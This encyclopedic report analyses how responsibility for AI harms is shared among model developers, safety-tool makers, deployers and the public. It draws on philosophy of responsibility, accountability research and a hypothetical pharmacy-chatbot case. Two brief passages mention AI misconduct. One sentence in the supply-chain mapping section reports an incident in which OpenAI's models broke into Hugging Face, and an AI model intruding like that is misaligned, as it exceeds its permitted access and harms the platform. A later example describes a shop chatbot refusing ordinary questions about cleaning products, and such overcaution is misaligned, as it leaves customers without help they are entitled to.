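# Dividing moral responsibility for AI between tool builders, deployers and the public

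## Who builds, deploys and is affected by AI, and what being responsible means

Moral responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI), a topic in applied ethics, engineering ethics and law, concerns who should prevent the harms that AI systems can do and who should answer for them when they happen. One difficulty is that firms seldom make AI products alone. A bank that offers its customers a chat assistant will usually build it on a model that another company trained, run it on rented computers and add software from other suppliers. The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that supply the models, data, computing power, tools and services behind such a product.

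Some of these suppliers make safety software, which tests AI systems, blocks bad outputs, watches systems in operation or proves that a system obeys a rule. Can the maker of a safety tool stay neutral about the values the tool serves, as a maker of rulers is presumably neutral about what people measure? And when an AI product harms someone, how should responsibility be divided among the toolmaker, the company that trained the model, the business that offered the product and the public? The questions are connected because toolmakers have a fair case for leaving the blame with others if they really are neutral, but that case is harder to make if they have built value judgements into their tools.

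### The parties

A model developer is an organisation that trains an AI model which others build on. A deployer uses an AI system on customers, staff or citizens. A tool builder is a person or organisation that makes software for testing, filtering, monitoring or verifying AI systems. One organisation may fill several of these roles. For example, NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a policy text from the US telecommunications agency, points out that a deployer that trains a bought model further on its own data also becomes a kind of developer.

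The public includes three groups in quite different positions. Users type the questions and read the answers. Affected people, such as a job applicant rejected by a screening program, feel the consequences whether or not they chose to use the system. Citizens can influence the rules. NIST's *Appendix A*, a list of AI roles from the US standards institute, has similar entries for end users, affected communities and the general public. It also has an entry for outside suppliers, with a note that their tolerance for risk may differ from the buyer's.

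The EU's AI Act uses broader categories, which are defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A "provider" develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. "Operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. There is no separate category for tool builders. A firm whose filter is an AI system could presumably count as the provider of that filter, but a firm that sells a list of test questions does not fit easily into any of the six categories.

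Tool builders make four main kinds of tools. One is the test suite, a fixed set of inputs with a method for scoring the outputs. An example is AILuminate, from the engineering consortium MLCommons. Its safety test for chat systems covers twelve categories of hazard and has more than 24,000 prompts in each language. MLCommons publishes half of the prompts for practice and keeps the other half private for the official test, so that developers cannot train their models on the test questions.

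A filter checks messages between the user and the model and blocks those that break a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* announces two models for this job that anyone may download, modify and use. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model classifies messages according to it. OpenAI writes, "The developer always decides what policy to use." OpenAI uses "developer" to mean whoever builds the application, who will often be a deployer in the sense used in this report.

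A monitor watches a system at work and reports to people, who decide what to do. The same OpenAI models can serve as monitors. The download page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists offline labelling, which means sorting messages after the fact, alongside filtering inputs and outputs. So the difference between a filter and a monitor may lie in where the deployer installs the program and what happens when it flags something.

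A proof tool performs formal verification. It produces a mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets its specification, which states exactly what the system must or must not do. Academic researchers developed Marabou, an open-source program that does this for neural networks. The user supplies a trained network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Marabou then searches for an input in that range whose output breaks the condition. If it finishes, it returns either such an input or a proof that none exists.

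In all four kinds, someone has to decide what counts as bad behaviour, but it is not always the tool builder. MLCommons chose the twelve hazard categories for its test, whereas OpenAI's customers set the policy for its filter and Marabou's users set the condition to be proved. At first sight, this gives the makers of the filter and the proof tool a better claim to neutrality than the makers of the test.

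### The pharmacy case

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant on its website, using a general-purpose model that a developer trained and offers to many kinds of business. The chain has bought a filter from a third firm to catch dangerous answers. It also has a rule that a pharmacist should review answers about medicines before customers receive them.

A customer with flu asks how much paracetamol she can take alongside a cold remedy. The remedy already contains paracetamol, but the model's answer doesn't account for this and gives too high a dose. The filter doesn't block the answer. The customer follows it for three days and ends up in hospital with liver damage.

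The chain is the deployer here, the filter firm is the tool builder and the customer is a user. If she had given the dose to her son, he would have been an affected person. "The deployer" can mean a company or somebody inside it, such as the pharmacist, who works for the chain. The story leaves open what the developer knew about medical uses of its model, what the filter firm had promised, and how many answers the pharmacist had to get through in an hour, and these facts could change the verdict.

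The assistant is not responsible for the wrong dose, even though the dose came from it. AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system, as Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) note in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, so no court can hold one liable. They argue that AI systems are not moral agents either, because such systems cannot choose not to act as they do. Philosophers have given other reasons, such as the lack of consciousness or understanding. Porter and colleagues do treat organisations as moral agents, because an organisation's agency ultimately comes down to that of the people in it, who can choose.

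### Five senses of "responsible"

"Responsible" has several meanings, so two people could give different answers to "who is responsible for the customer's injury?" without disagreeing. Modern lists of these meanings mostly go back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart distinguish five, according to a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They did so to address the problem of many hands, in which people can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but not any one of its members.

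| Sense | Meaning | Question in the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Having to explain one's part in what happened | Who must explain how the wrong dose reached the customer? |
| Blameworthiness | Deserving blame for what happened | Did anyone act badly enough to deserve blame? |
| Liability | Having to make good the harm, usually by paying | Who must pay for her treatment and lost wages? |
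| Duty | Having to see to it that something happens, or does not | Who must make sure that wrong doses do not reach customers? |
| Virtue | Readiness to take on duties, with care and judgement | Who would look into odd answers about doses even if no rule required it? |

Accountability, blameworthiness and liability are backward-looking because they concern something that has already happened, while duty and virtue are forward-looking. Virtue is the least familiar of the five, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have paid it very little attention. It may matter more than usual for tool builders, since a firm mentioned in few rules has few written duties to guide it.

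Terms for these kinds of responsibility vary. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for deserving blame, listed in the table as blameworthiness. They call duty "role-responsibility", because duties often come with a job. They also list causal responsibility, which carries no moral judgement. For example, a storm can be causally responsible for a shipwreck.

Forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility are linked, since people are often blamed for neglecting a duty. But the duty must have been fair. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. They give the example of a self-driving car that requires the human to take over immediately, without warning. Nobody can do that reliably, so it is a poor duty. A rule that one pharmacist check five hundred answers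 an hour would fail for the same reason, even if the chain had written it clearly.

Responsibility is also owed to somebody. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI treats it as a relation between parties, and *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military AI that takes up the declaration, concludes that one should ask to whom an agent is responsible as well as for what. This complicates the pharmacy case, because the chain deals directly with the customer, while the filter firm has a contract with the chain and doesn't know she exists.

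### When blame is fair

Most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012): a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. Blame also requires a general capacity to act responsibly and wrongdoing.

Capacity means being able to understand a situation, reason about it and control oneself. Small children lack it, but one can normally assume it in disputes between firms and professionals.

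Causal contribution is easy to establish, because Porter and colleagues require only that someone was *a* cause of the harm, not that they were the main one. They suggest a test that lawyers know as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Suppose that worn brakes, a wet road and high speed were together enough to produce a crash, but the road and speed would not have been enough without the worn brakes. Then the brakes were a cause, and so was whatever the garage did to leave them worn. Plenty of people will pass this test after any accident, so passing it cannot settle who is to blame. Still, people commonly confuse causing harm with being to blame for it. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises people investigating harm to patients to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because readers so readily take it as an accusation.

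The knowledge condition excuses people who could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the case of a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, as an experiment, and it spread much faster than he or she had expected. Few people had any experience of worms at the time, so it is unclear whether the release was negligent. Nobody would accept the same excuse today, because what counts as foreseeable changes as people learn more about a technology. Ignorance can also come from how a product is sold. Judges in several US states have used software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A 2016 investigation showed that they did not fully understand how it arrived at the scores, partly because the method was a trade secret.

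According to the encyclopedia, freedom is probably the most important of the conditions and one of the most contested. Someone acting under force or threat clearly lacks freedom, but cases at work are mostly less clear. An engineer whose manager overrules a safety objection is less free than the manager, but much freer than someone acting at gunpoint.

The remaining condition for blame is wrongdoing. Porter and colleagues say the person must have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people generally owe one another. A surgeon may operate flawlessly and the patient may still die. Even if the operation caused the death, and the surgeon knew of the risk and could have declined to operate, the surgeon did nothing blameworthy. Porter and colleagues add that whether someone meets the conditions for blame will often be a matter of degree, so a person may be partly at fault.

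### Owing compensation without being to blame

A person can be liable for harm without being to blame for it. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (Spafford, 2025) gives a well-known example, adapted from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard survives by breaking a window to get into an empty cabin. Nearly everyone agrees that the hiker did the right thing, and many also think that the hiker should pay for the window.

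A court decided a similar dispute in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm rose, with winds of at least fifty miles an hour. No tug would come, so the crew kept the ship tied up through the night and replaced each rope as it frayed, sometimes with a thicker one, while the waves threw the hull against the dock. The Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) found that the crew had shown good judgement and prudent seamanship. It still upheld an award of $500 to the dock's owners, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship in a way that damaged the dock. The majority said the ship's owners would have owed nothing if the ropes had broken without negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock. Two judges dissented, arguing that the damage was an inevitable accident and that anyone who builds a dock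 and contracts to moor ships there accepts that risk.

Spafford argues against any general rule that whoever infringes another person's rights must pay, using the following case. A computer glitch sends you an email in your neighbour's name, giving you permission to do something. You do it in good faith, and your neighbour suffers a large loss. You have wronged your neighbour, but you weren't careless, and it seems unfair that you should bear the whole loss. This case is a stronger objection to the general rule than to the verdict on the *Reynolds*. The ship's crew knowingly damaged the dock to protect something worth more, whereas you had no idea that anyone would lose by what you did. A company that sells an AI product knowing that a small share of its answers will be wrong resembles the shipowners at least in acting knowingly, even if it has taken every reasonable precaution.

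## How responsibility gets lost when many people contribute

At least four parties contributed to the pharmacy's wrong answer: the model developer, the filter firm, the chain and the pharmacist who was supposed to review it. Each can truthfully say that the others contributed too. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, who first identified this problem in government, called it "the problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute to a decision, and in such different ways, that it is hard to call any of them morally responsible. The usual answers were to blame whoever was at the top or to blame the whole government. Thompson thought that both distorted the idea of responsibility, and proposed judging officials individually, by what they had caused and whether they had acted knowingly and freely. In *Designing Responsibility*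 (2017), he objects that blaming only the organisation makes its members all equally guilty or all innocent, whatever each of them did.

Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart defined the problem more narrowly in their 2015 book. In Thompson's version there may well be a culprit whom nobody can identify, whereas in theirs even an investigator who knew everything that everybody did would find no culprit. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they describe a separate version of the problem for each of their five senses of responsibility. A gap in one sense need not be a gap in another. For example, the pharmacy chain might have to pay the customer's bills, as the owners of the *Reynolds* had to pay for the dock, even if nobody deserved blame.

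### How each member can escape blame

In *The Problem of Many Hands*, from a TU Delft engineering ethics course, person A studies the atomic properties of a new fire-resistant material, B designs a firefighters' suit from it, C runs the fire brigade and hired B, and D is in charge of cleaning the suits. The material turns out to be carcinogenic after contact with washing powder, and a cleaner dies. The course concludes that none of the four is individually responsible.

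Their excuses would presumably differ for each condition for blame. None of the four could plead incapacity, since all are competent adults. They could not easily deny causation either, because each person's work was a necessary part of what led to the death. Still, C could say that another director would have bought the same suits, and A could say that another laboratory would have studied the same material.

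Ignorance is a better excuse. A understood the material but had nothing to do with laundry, while D understood laundry but had no reason to think about chemistry. *Gone with the Wind*, a paper on contamination from genetically modified crops, points out that limited knowledge affects three of the usual conditions for responsibility. Someone who knows little about an action can hardly foresee its results or recognize that it breaks a norm, and other people will struggle to trace what it caused.

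B and D can also say that they weren't entirely free, because B worked to the brigade's order and D washed what the brigade wore. All four can deny wrongdoing by saying that they did their jobs. *The Food Warden*, a paper on synthetic biology, uses the philosopher Robert Goodin's distinction between a duty, which prescribes an action, and a responsibility, which prescribes an outcome. Everyone in the fire-suit case may have done their duty, but nobody had the job of making sure that the suit was safe to wear and wash.

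The group seems more to blame than its members because the four of them together had the knowledge and authority to prevent the death. Testing the cloth once with washing powder might have been enough. But the example is less clear-cut than the course suggests. A clothing designer knows that people will wash the clothes, so B arguably should have asked for that test.

Thompson is similarly sceptical about the standard excuses. If "someone else would have done it" excuses one person, it also excuses every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore accepts that an act can be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it, much as under the NESS test. Ignorance doesn't excuse people who could not have predicted a particular mistake but should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. For example, an executive who rewards a drilling crew for finishing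 fast should expect somebody to cut corners on safety. Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they disliked their options. Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, still makes a choice.

Thompson also advises people to describe the outcome narrowly. Perhaps nobody is responsible for all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but particular people are responsible for skipping the usual precautions when they drilled the well. In the same way, "who is responsible for the customer's liver damage?" may have no good answer, while "who let answers about medicines go out before a pharmacist had seen them?" probably does.

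This recovers much of the lost responsibility. Thompson admits that it doesn't recover all of it, because in a large disaster each person's fault is small compared with the harm. Even if investigators blamed everyone exactly as much as they deserved, the total blame would still not match the harm.

### Four barriers in computing

Software makes some of these excuses easier to use. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to the four barriers and examines what changes when a system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote.

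One barrier to assigning responsibility is the problem of "many hands", in which many people contribute to a system. Nissenbaum found it in companies where no one person makes all the decisions, in programs where separate teams write separate parts, in programs that rely on other programs, and in systems where the hardware may be at fault instead of the code. Machine learning adds to the problem because people have to define the task, collect data, choose a type of model, train it many times, pick the best version and watch it in use, and they often go back and repeat earlier steps. Bias from the choice of data can grow at later stages. Many firms also start from a model that another company trained, which is itself the work of many people. Its makers designed it for general use and its buyers apply it to something specific, so harm may come from the mismatch. Cooper and colleagues suggest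 that the original maker may share the blame if it described the intended uses too vaguely. They consider tracing such harms a technical challenge that people can address.

Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. If every large program has errors, nobody has to answer for them. But what counts as inevitable changes. Once good debugging tools exist, a programmer who doesn't use them looks careless, so a toolmaker can raise the standard that everyone else has to meet. Learning systems have made errors easier to excuse, because some of their errors really are hard to avoid. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can say that they expected some wrong diagnoses. If accuracy falls well below 94% in use, they can call that a bug too, when the real cause may be negligence or patients who differ from those in the training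 data.

People also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the harm but has no intentions. In the 2022 version, developers can point to a mathematical guarantee instead. If the cancer detector makes no more errors than its developers promised, they may treat each missed tumour as a property of the system, although people chose that error rate and decided it was good enough. Cooper and colleagues note that developers can switch between excuses. If nobody accepts the guarantee as an answer to one patient's injury, they can call that error a bug, and if that fails, they can go back to the guarantee.

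Northpointe's software scores defendants' risk of reoffending. After journalists reported racial bias in the scores, the company replied that mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to a measure on which its software showed no bias. The mathematics may be right, but someone still has to choose which measure to use. The seller of a filter with a published error rate could defend it in the same way.

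The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, where software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licences to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. According to Cooper and colleagues, suppliers of learning systems also cite trade secrets when they refuse independent audits. Some manufacturers blame users for misusing the product, and Cooper and colleagues give Tesla's response to accidents with its Autopilot driving feature as an example.

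These barriers depend partly on what people will tolerate. Many researchers expected developers to correct for unfair discrimination by AI systems and worked on methods for doing so, though they could have dismissed it as a bug or an unavoidable result of learning from biased data. Cooper and colleagues take this as evidence that the barriers can be weakened. Their argument is conceptual, though, so it cannot establish how often the excuses succeed.

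### Whether a group can be guilty when its members are not

The philosopher Philip Pettit uses a fact about voting to argue that a group can be responsible for something when no member is. Suppose three managers at the pharmacy chain must decide whether to launch the assistant. They agree to launch it only if the model is accurate enough, the filter works and the pharmacists can keep up with the reviews. They vote on each condition separately.

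| | Is the model accurate enough? | Does the filter work? | Can the pharmacists keep up? | Should it launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Omar | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Jan | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the agreed rule |

All three committee members think the launch is a mistake, but by following its procedure the committee approves it anyway. Pettit concludes that in such cases the group is responsible and none of its members are. He also worries that if nobody held the group responsible, people would have an incentive to organise themselves so that they could profit from harm without answering for it.

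Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider conclusions like this "too quick". They think philosophers have found gaps mainly because they have not formally analysed how individual choices combine. In their own analysis, responsibility depends partly on whether each person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, apply this to Pettit's committee. Ruth could have voted "no" on all three questions, whatever she thought of the filter and the pharmacists, and so could the others. The gap appears only if voting strategically in this way is wrong.

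Lying about the filter may well be wrong on a safety committee, because Ruth's colleagues need her honest opinion and a false one could mislead them in later decisions. But she had an alternative to lying or staying silent. If the members could see how each had voted, any of them could have pointed out that all three opposed the launch and asked for a vote on the launch itself. Anyone who could have done this and didn't bears at least some responsibility.

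Other philosophers reject Pettit's conclusion on more general grounds. *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) denies that groups can be morally responsible when their members are not, and explains collective responsibility through the agency of individuals. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* grants for the sake of argument that corporations can be morally responsible, but argues that we shouldn't assign them responsibility because doing so achieves nothing useful that other means could not. Thompson thinks the dispute has little practical importance. A court can fine a company whether or not it is a moral agent, and either way individuals will feel the effects and have to make the changes.

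Braham and van Hees accept that some gaps are real. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they miss each other because each goes to a different one. Neither could have done anything at that point to make a missed meeting less likely, so Braham and van Hees hold neither responsible and call the case a "responsibility void". They had earlier argued that voids are unlikely in committees, but they concede that this argument is less convincing outside committees and that some failures of coordination are serious. One of their examples is a share-cropping arrangement in India that the economist Samuel Bowles considers a source of poverty.

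Something similar could happen between firms. The filter firm might leave doses to the pharmacist while the pharmacy chain assumes that the filter covers them. But firms with a contract can usually ask each other, so they have a weaker excuse than the two friends.

Getting rid of voids can leave different people responsible for different features of the same result, a drawback that Braham and van Hees call "fragmentation". They illustrate it with a hiring committee that must choose between Ben and Alice, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chair breaks it in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for the hiring of a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but is not responsible for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie shares responsibility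 for the hiring of a man, but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

When a group makes a decision, there may be a void, meaning that no one is responsible for some feature of the outcome, or responsibility may be fragmented, meaning that different people are responsible for different features. Braham and van Hees prove that a decision procedure will produce one or the other for at least some combination of choices, unless one person can force any outcome whatever the others do. They prefer to accept fragmentation. The theorem assumes that people have the relevant knowledge about their situation, and the troublesome combination of choices might never occur in practice. It also allows any feature of an outcome to count, even whether a newly hired colleague is bald, although Braham and van Hees doubt that all the voids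 would concern trivial features.

The result fits Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly, which also divides responsibility. In the pharmacy case, the developer might answer for a model that didn't account for the paracetamol in the cold remedy, the filter firm for failing to block a dangerous dose, and the chain for sending the answer without review. That is much better than nobody answering for anything. But these faults led to a single injury, the customer's liver damage, and someone still has to decide how much each fault should count. Braham and van Hees acknowledge that people who want to avoid blame can contest any such weighting.

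### Machines that nobody could predict

The problem of many hands arises because many people contribute, and it can occur even with a steam boiler that behaves exactly as its manual describes. Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally expect a machine's maker or operator to answer for what it does, because they can control it or at least predict it. Matthias argued that when a machine learns, its maker and operator may be unable, even in principle, to predict what it will do. It would then be unfair to blame them, and there would be nobody else to blame. Such a gap could arise even if one person built and ran the machine alone.

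The main reply is that such gaps are rare or that people can close them. Thompson's standard for ignorance, though developed for officials and executives, supports the claim that they are rare. The pharmacy's suppliers could not have predicted the exact answer this customer got. But anyone who offers the public a language model for questions about medicines should know by now that it will sometimes get a dose wrong, and that is enough to create a duty to take precautions. If this is right, Matthias's gap covers only harms of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. Some harms will be like that, especially when a technology is new, as with the early computer worm.

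Institutions might close the remaining gaps by deciding in advance who will answer for a machine. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* proposes this for weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. It argues that a person is responsible when an institution has fairly assigned them that responsibility, much as institutions may assign people fair shares of wealth. The paper presents this as a supplement to ordinary individual responsibility under particular conditions. The proposal seems most convincing for duties, explanations and compensation. It is less clear that assigning someone blame can make them deserve it, since an officer who accepted the role and took every precaution has done nothing wrong.

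### Giving someone the job of oversight

Thompson's later proposal also assigns responsibility in advance, but for the organisation rather than the machine. Many disasters come from a badly designed organisation, so Thompson suggests asking who designed it and who could have changed it. For past failures, this soon leads back to the problem of many hands. Some of the designers have left, some knew about the defects but lacked the power to fix them, and others had the power but did not know. Thompson therefore proposes appointing particular people now to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many people contribute to the next disaster.

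Thompson wants these overseers to be independent and well informed, but admits that the two aims conflict, because people often learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. The overseers also need to know who made which decisions in the past. Thompson criticises the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for avoiding this question. Its report contained sentences such as "Information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it, so a reformer could not tell which offices to change.

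The proposal is easiest to carry out inside one organisation, where a board or a minister can create the post. An AI supply chain has no board and resembles what van de Poel and colleagues call an "occasional collection", a set of people or organisations with no common aim that others can still reasonably expect to come together to prevent harm. Their case study is a manure-processing plant in the Netherlands, which involved individual farmers, farming organisations, a ministry and the European Community. Some philosophers doubt that such a collection can be responsible for anything. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that when unconnected people fail to act together, each may be responsible for failing to contribute, but there is no further entity to blame. If so, blaming "the AI supply chain" for the wrong dose achieves nothing until someone says which firm should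 have done what.

One of Thompson's cases is the oil rig explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, which killed eleven workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. A national commission found mistakes by three companies, BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and the workers did not know at the time who was in charge on the rig. Several government agencies oversaw the drilling, but none had authority over all of it. The main regulator had the conflicting jobs of encouraging drilling and keeping it safe, and the government later split it into three parts. Thompson would add a citizens' council to challenge the experts, with clear rules about which body takes priority when they disagree.

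The other case, that of the credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007, is closer to the position of firms that test AI. Banks paid the agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell. An agency that gave low ratings would soon lose the client, and this business supplied nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. The US Senate adopted a plan under which an independent board would choose the agency for each new issue of these securities. The bank would still pay, whether or not it liked the rating. The board would not repeat the agencies' work by checking individual ratings. A similar board could assign testers to AI products, and the developer would pay but have no say in the choice.

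Both remedies depend on a government with power over all the firms involved, and even governments with that power have been reluctant to use it. Congress dropped the rating board from the final law. It also failed to pass legislation to extend citizens' councils for oil beyond Alaska, where one already existed. After the 2001 attacks, it created a single director of national intelligence, as the commission had recommended, but never gave the director the control over budgets and staff that the job required.

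Without such an authority, Thompson's proposal can still help within each firm. The pharmacy chain could make one manager responsible for how the model, the filter and the pharmacists' review work together. That manager could limit the number of answers each pharmacist has to check, or switch the assistant off. But if the fault lay in the model or the filter, the manager could only stop using the product or ask the supplier to fix it.

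## What each firm in the AI supply chain can see and control

The manager in charge of the pharmacy chain's assistant would probably know very little about how the model and the filter work. Software engineers have encouraged this kind of ignorance since the 1970s, when they began to build large programs from modules, self-contained parts that each do a particular job. A module's maker tells other programmers what to put in and what will come out, and hides the rest. This "information hiding" lets other people use the module without learning how it works, and lets the maker improve it without consulting them.

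In the pharmacy case, the chain sends the customer's question to the model over the internet and gets an answer back. Its programmers never see how the developer trained the model, and nobody at the developer needs to know that the question came from a customer with flu. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, write that working in this way lets people specialise and pass code quickly from one team to the next. They note that the evidence on quality is mixed. Programmers may find modular software easier to repair, but a program with too many small modules can go wrong where the modules meet.

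Modularity weakens two of the conditions for blame, knowledge and control. A firm that never learns how customers use its product has trouble foreseeing the harm they might do with it. Firms also cannot repair a component if they have no access to its inner workings.

With AI, control and knowledge often belong to different firms. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, note that software companies used to hand over a copy of a program, whereas an AI supplier usually runs the model on computers it owns or manages and sells access to it. The supplier can therefore change the model, alter the terms or withdraw the service after customers have built products around it. Most customers get a standard take-it-or-leave-it contract. So the developer may have the most control over the answers a pharmacy's AI assistant gives without knowing that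 the pharmacy uses its model.

One of the main benefits of modules is that engineers can usually isolate one that fails and then fix or replace it. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that this is much harder in AI supply chains. A developer's update can bring new errors into a customer's product, and the customer may neither notice the change nor be able to undo it. They imagine a shop whose chatbot refuses ordinary questions about cleaning products or BB guns because the model's developer treated those topics as unacceptable. The shop would lose customers and might have to guess why.

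### Mapping who supplies whom

Until recently nobody had much systematic information on how many organisations are involved in AI or how they depend on one another. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues tried to collect it from public documents. They began with 36 model providers, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Mistral. For each month since November 2022, they searched Google for each provider's name together with words such as "partnership", "licensing" and "acquisition". They then used a language model to record, from every page they could download, which organisations supplied, funded, owned or regulated which others. By the end of October 2026 they had more than 13,000 documents, which mentioned about 9,700 actors.

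The best-connected tenth of the companies accounted for about 80% of the ties. Their share was about 85% for models, slightly higher for chips and computing power, and 71% for data. These figures count reported ties rather than market share, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting them by revenue would show more concentration. The search started from 36 large providers, though, so it was bound to find many ties to them.

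Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration has been rising, and two of their three measures support this. The third, the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same degree of concentration, has also risen, which alone would suggest that ties are becoming more spread out.

The largest firms connect separate clusters of the network. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic each have ties to at least 350 organisations outside their own cluster of close associates, so a fault at any of them could affect many firms that have little to do with one another. Some models also reach the firms that use them through another company rather than directly from the developer. IBM, for instance, rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, and ByteDance has used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.

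Public documents omit deals that companies keep secret, press releases exaggerate, and the search covered mainly pages in English. About 80% of the ties appear in only one document, whereas 35 documents cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cen and colleagues checked 50 random entries against their sources. They confirmed 45, could not check four, and found one error, a deal recorded as proposed that was already in place. The entries therefore seem mostly accurate, but this check cannot show how many ties are missing.

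The searches looked for deals involving large model providers, so they may be especially likely to miss makers of safety tools. A firm that sells safety filters to pharmacies, for example, might never announce such a deal. A recorded tie also doesn't show what the supplier told its customer, or whether the customer asked.

### How far each firm can see

Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of a firm's view its "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but little beyond that. Even its knowledge of the companies it deals with directly is incomplete. AI suppliers typically do little to check who their customers are or what they intend to do. Customers seldom have access to the model, or to details of how the supplier trained and tested it.

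In the pharmacy case, the three firms might be in the following positions.

| Firm | What it probably knows | What it may not know | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's general weaknesses | That a pharmacy uses the model to answer questions about doses | The model and its terms of use |
| Filter firm | Which answers the filter catches in the firm's own tests | What this model tends to get wrong, and whether a pharmacist reviews the answers | The filter |
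| Pharmacy chain | What customers ask, and which remedies contain paracetamol | How the suppliers tested the model and the filter | Which questions the assistant may answer, and how many answers each pharmacist reviews |

Anyone assessing the risk to customers would need to combine what all three firms know. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no single firm knows enough to assess risk reliably, which is a problem for laws that require firms to assess their own risks.

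The suppliers involved can also change from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues describe a video system that detects a face, sends it to another service to identify the person and then, depending on who it is, alerts a third. Nobody can list all the suppliers involved until the process has run. AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal, make the suppliers even harder to predict. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that an agent can recruit other AI systems as assistants, some of which may be untrustworthy.

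Reed and colleagues give three reasons why risks stay unknown to the final user, by which they mainly mean a business, such as a bank, that uses AI in its own work. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. They may not know that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way the parts work together and appear only when the business starts to use them.

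Such an interaction could have caused the wrong dose. Suppose the filter blocks any dose above the normal daily maximum. The model recommends an amount of paracetamol that would be safe by itself, so the filter allows it, but the paracetamol in the cold remedy makes the total dangerous. If the developer tested the model on one medicine at a time and the filter firm tested the filter on one dose at a time, neither would find the problem.

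Firms can see further along the supply chain if they make an effort. Cobbe and colleagues suggest checks on new customers, like those banks carry out, and technical methods for tracking how data moves between firms. Customer checks may identify only the next firm or two in the chain, but here the next firm would be enough, since the developer would learn that it was selling to a pharmacy. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible but also consider what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

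### Whose job engineers think it is

A firm is unlikely to look beyond its immediate business if its engineers think doing so is somebody else's job. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who worked on AI about how they saw their responsibility for harm. They recruited participants through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid services and recommendations from other participants. The group included four university researchers, seven contributors to open-source projects and employees of eight companies. All but one of the participants were men.

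The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they usually thought preventing it was someone else's job. A university researcher who had developed a general method for improving models could think of no worrying misuse of it beyond those possible with any machine learning. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the system. The technical lead of a company that made virtual-reality software for the defence industry worked closer to clients, but was relieved that programme managers dealt with them.

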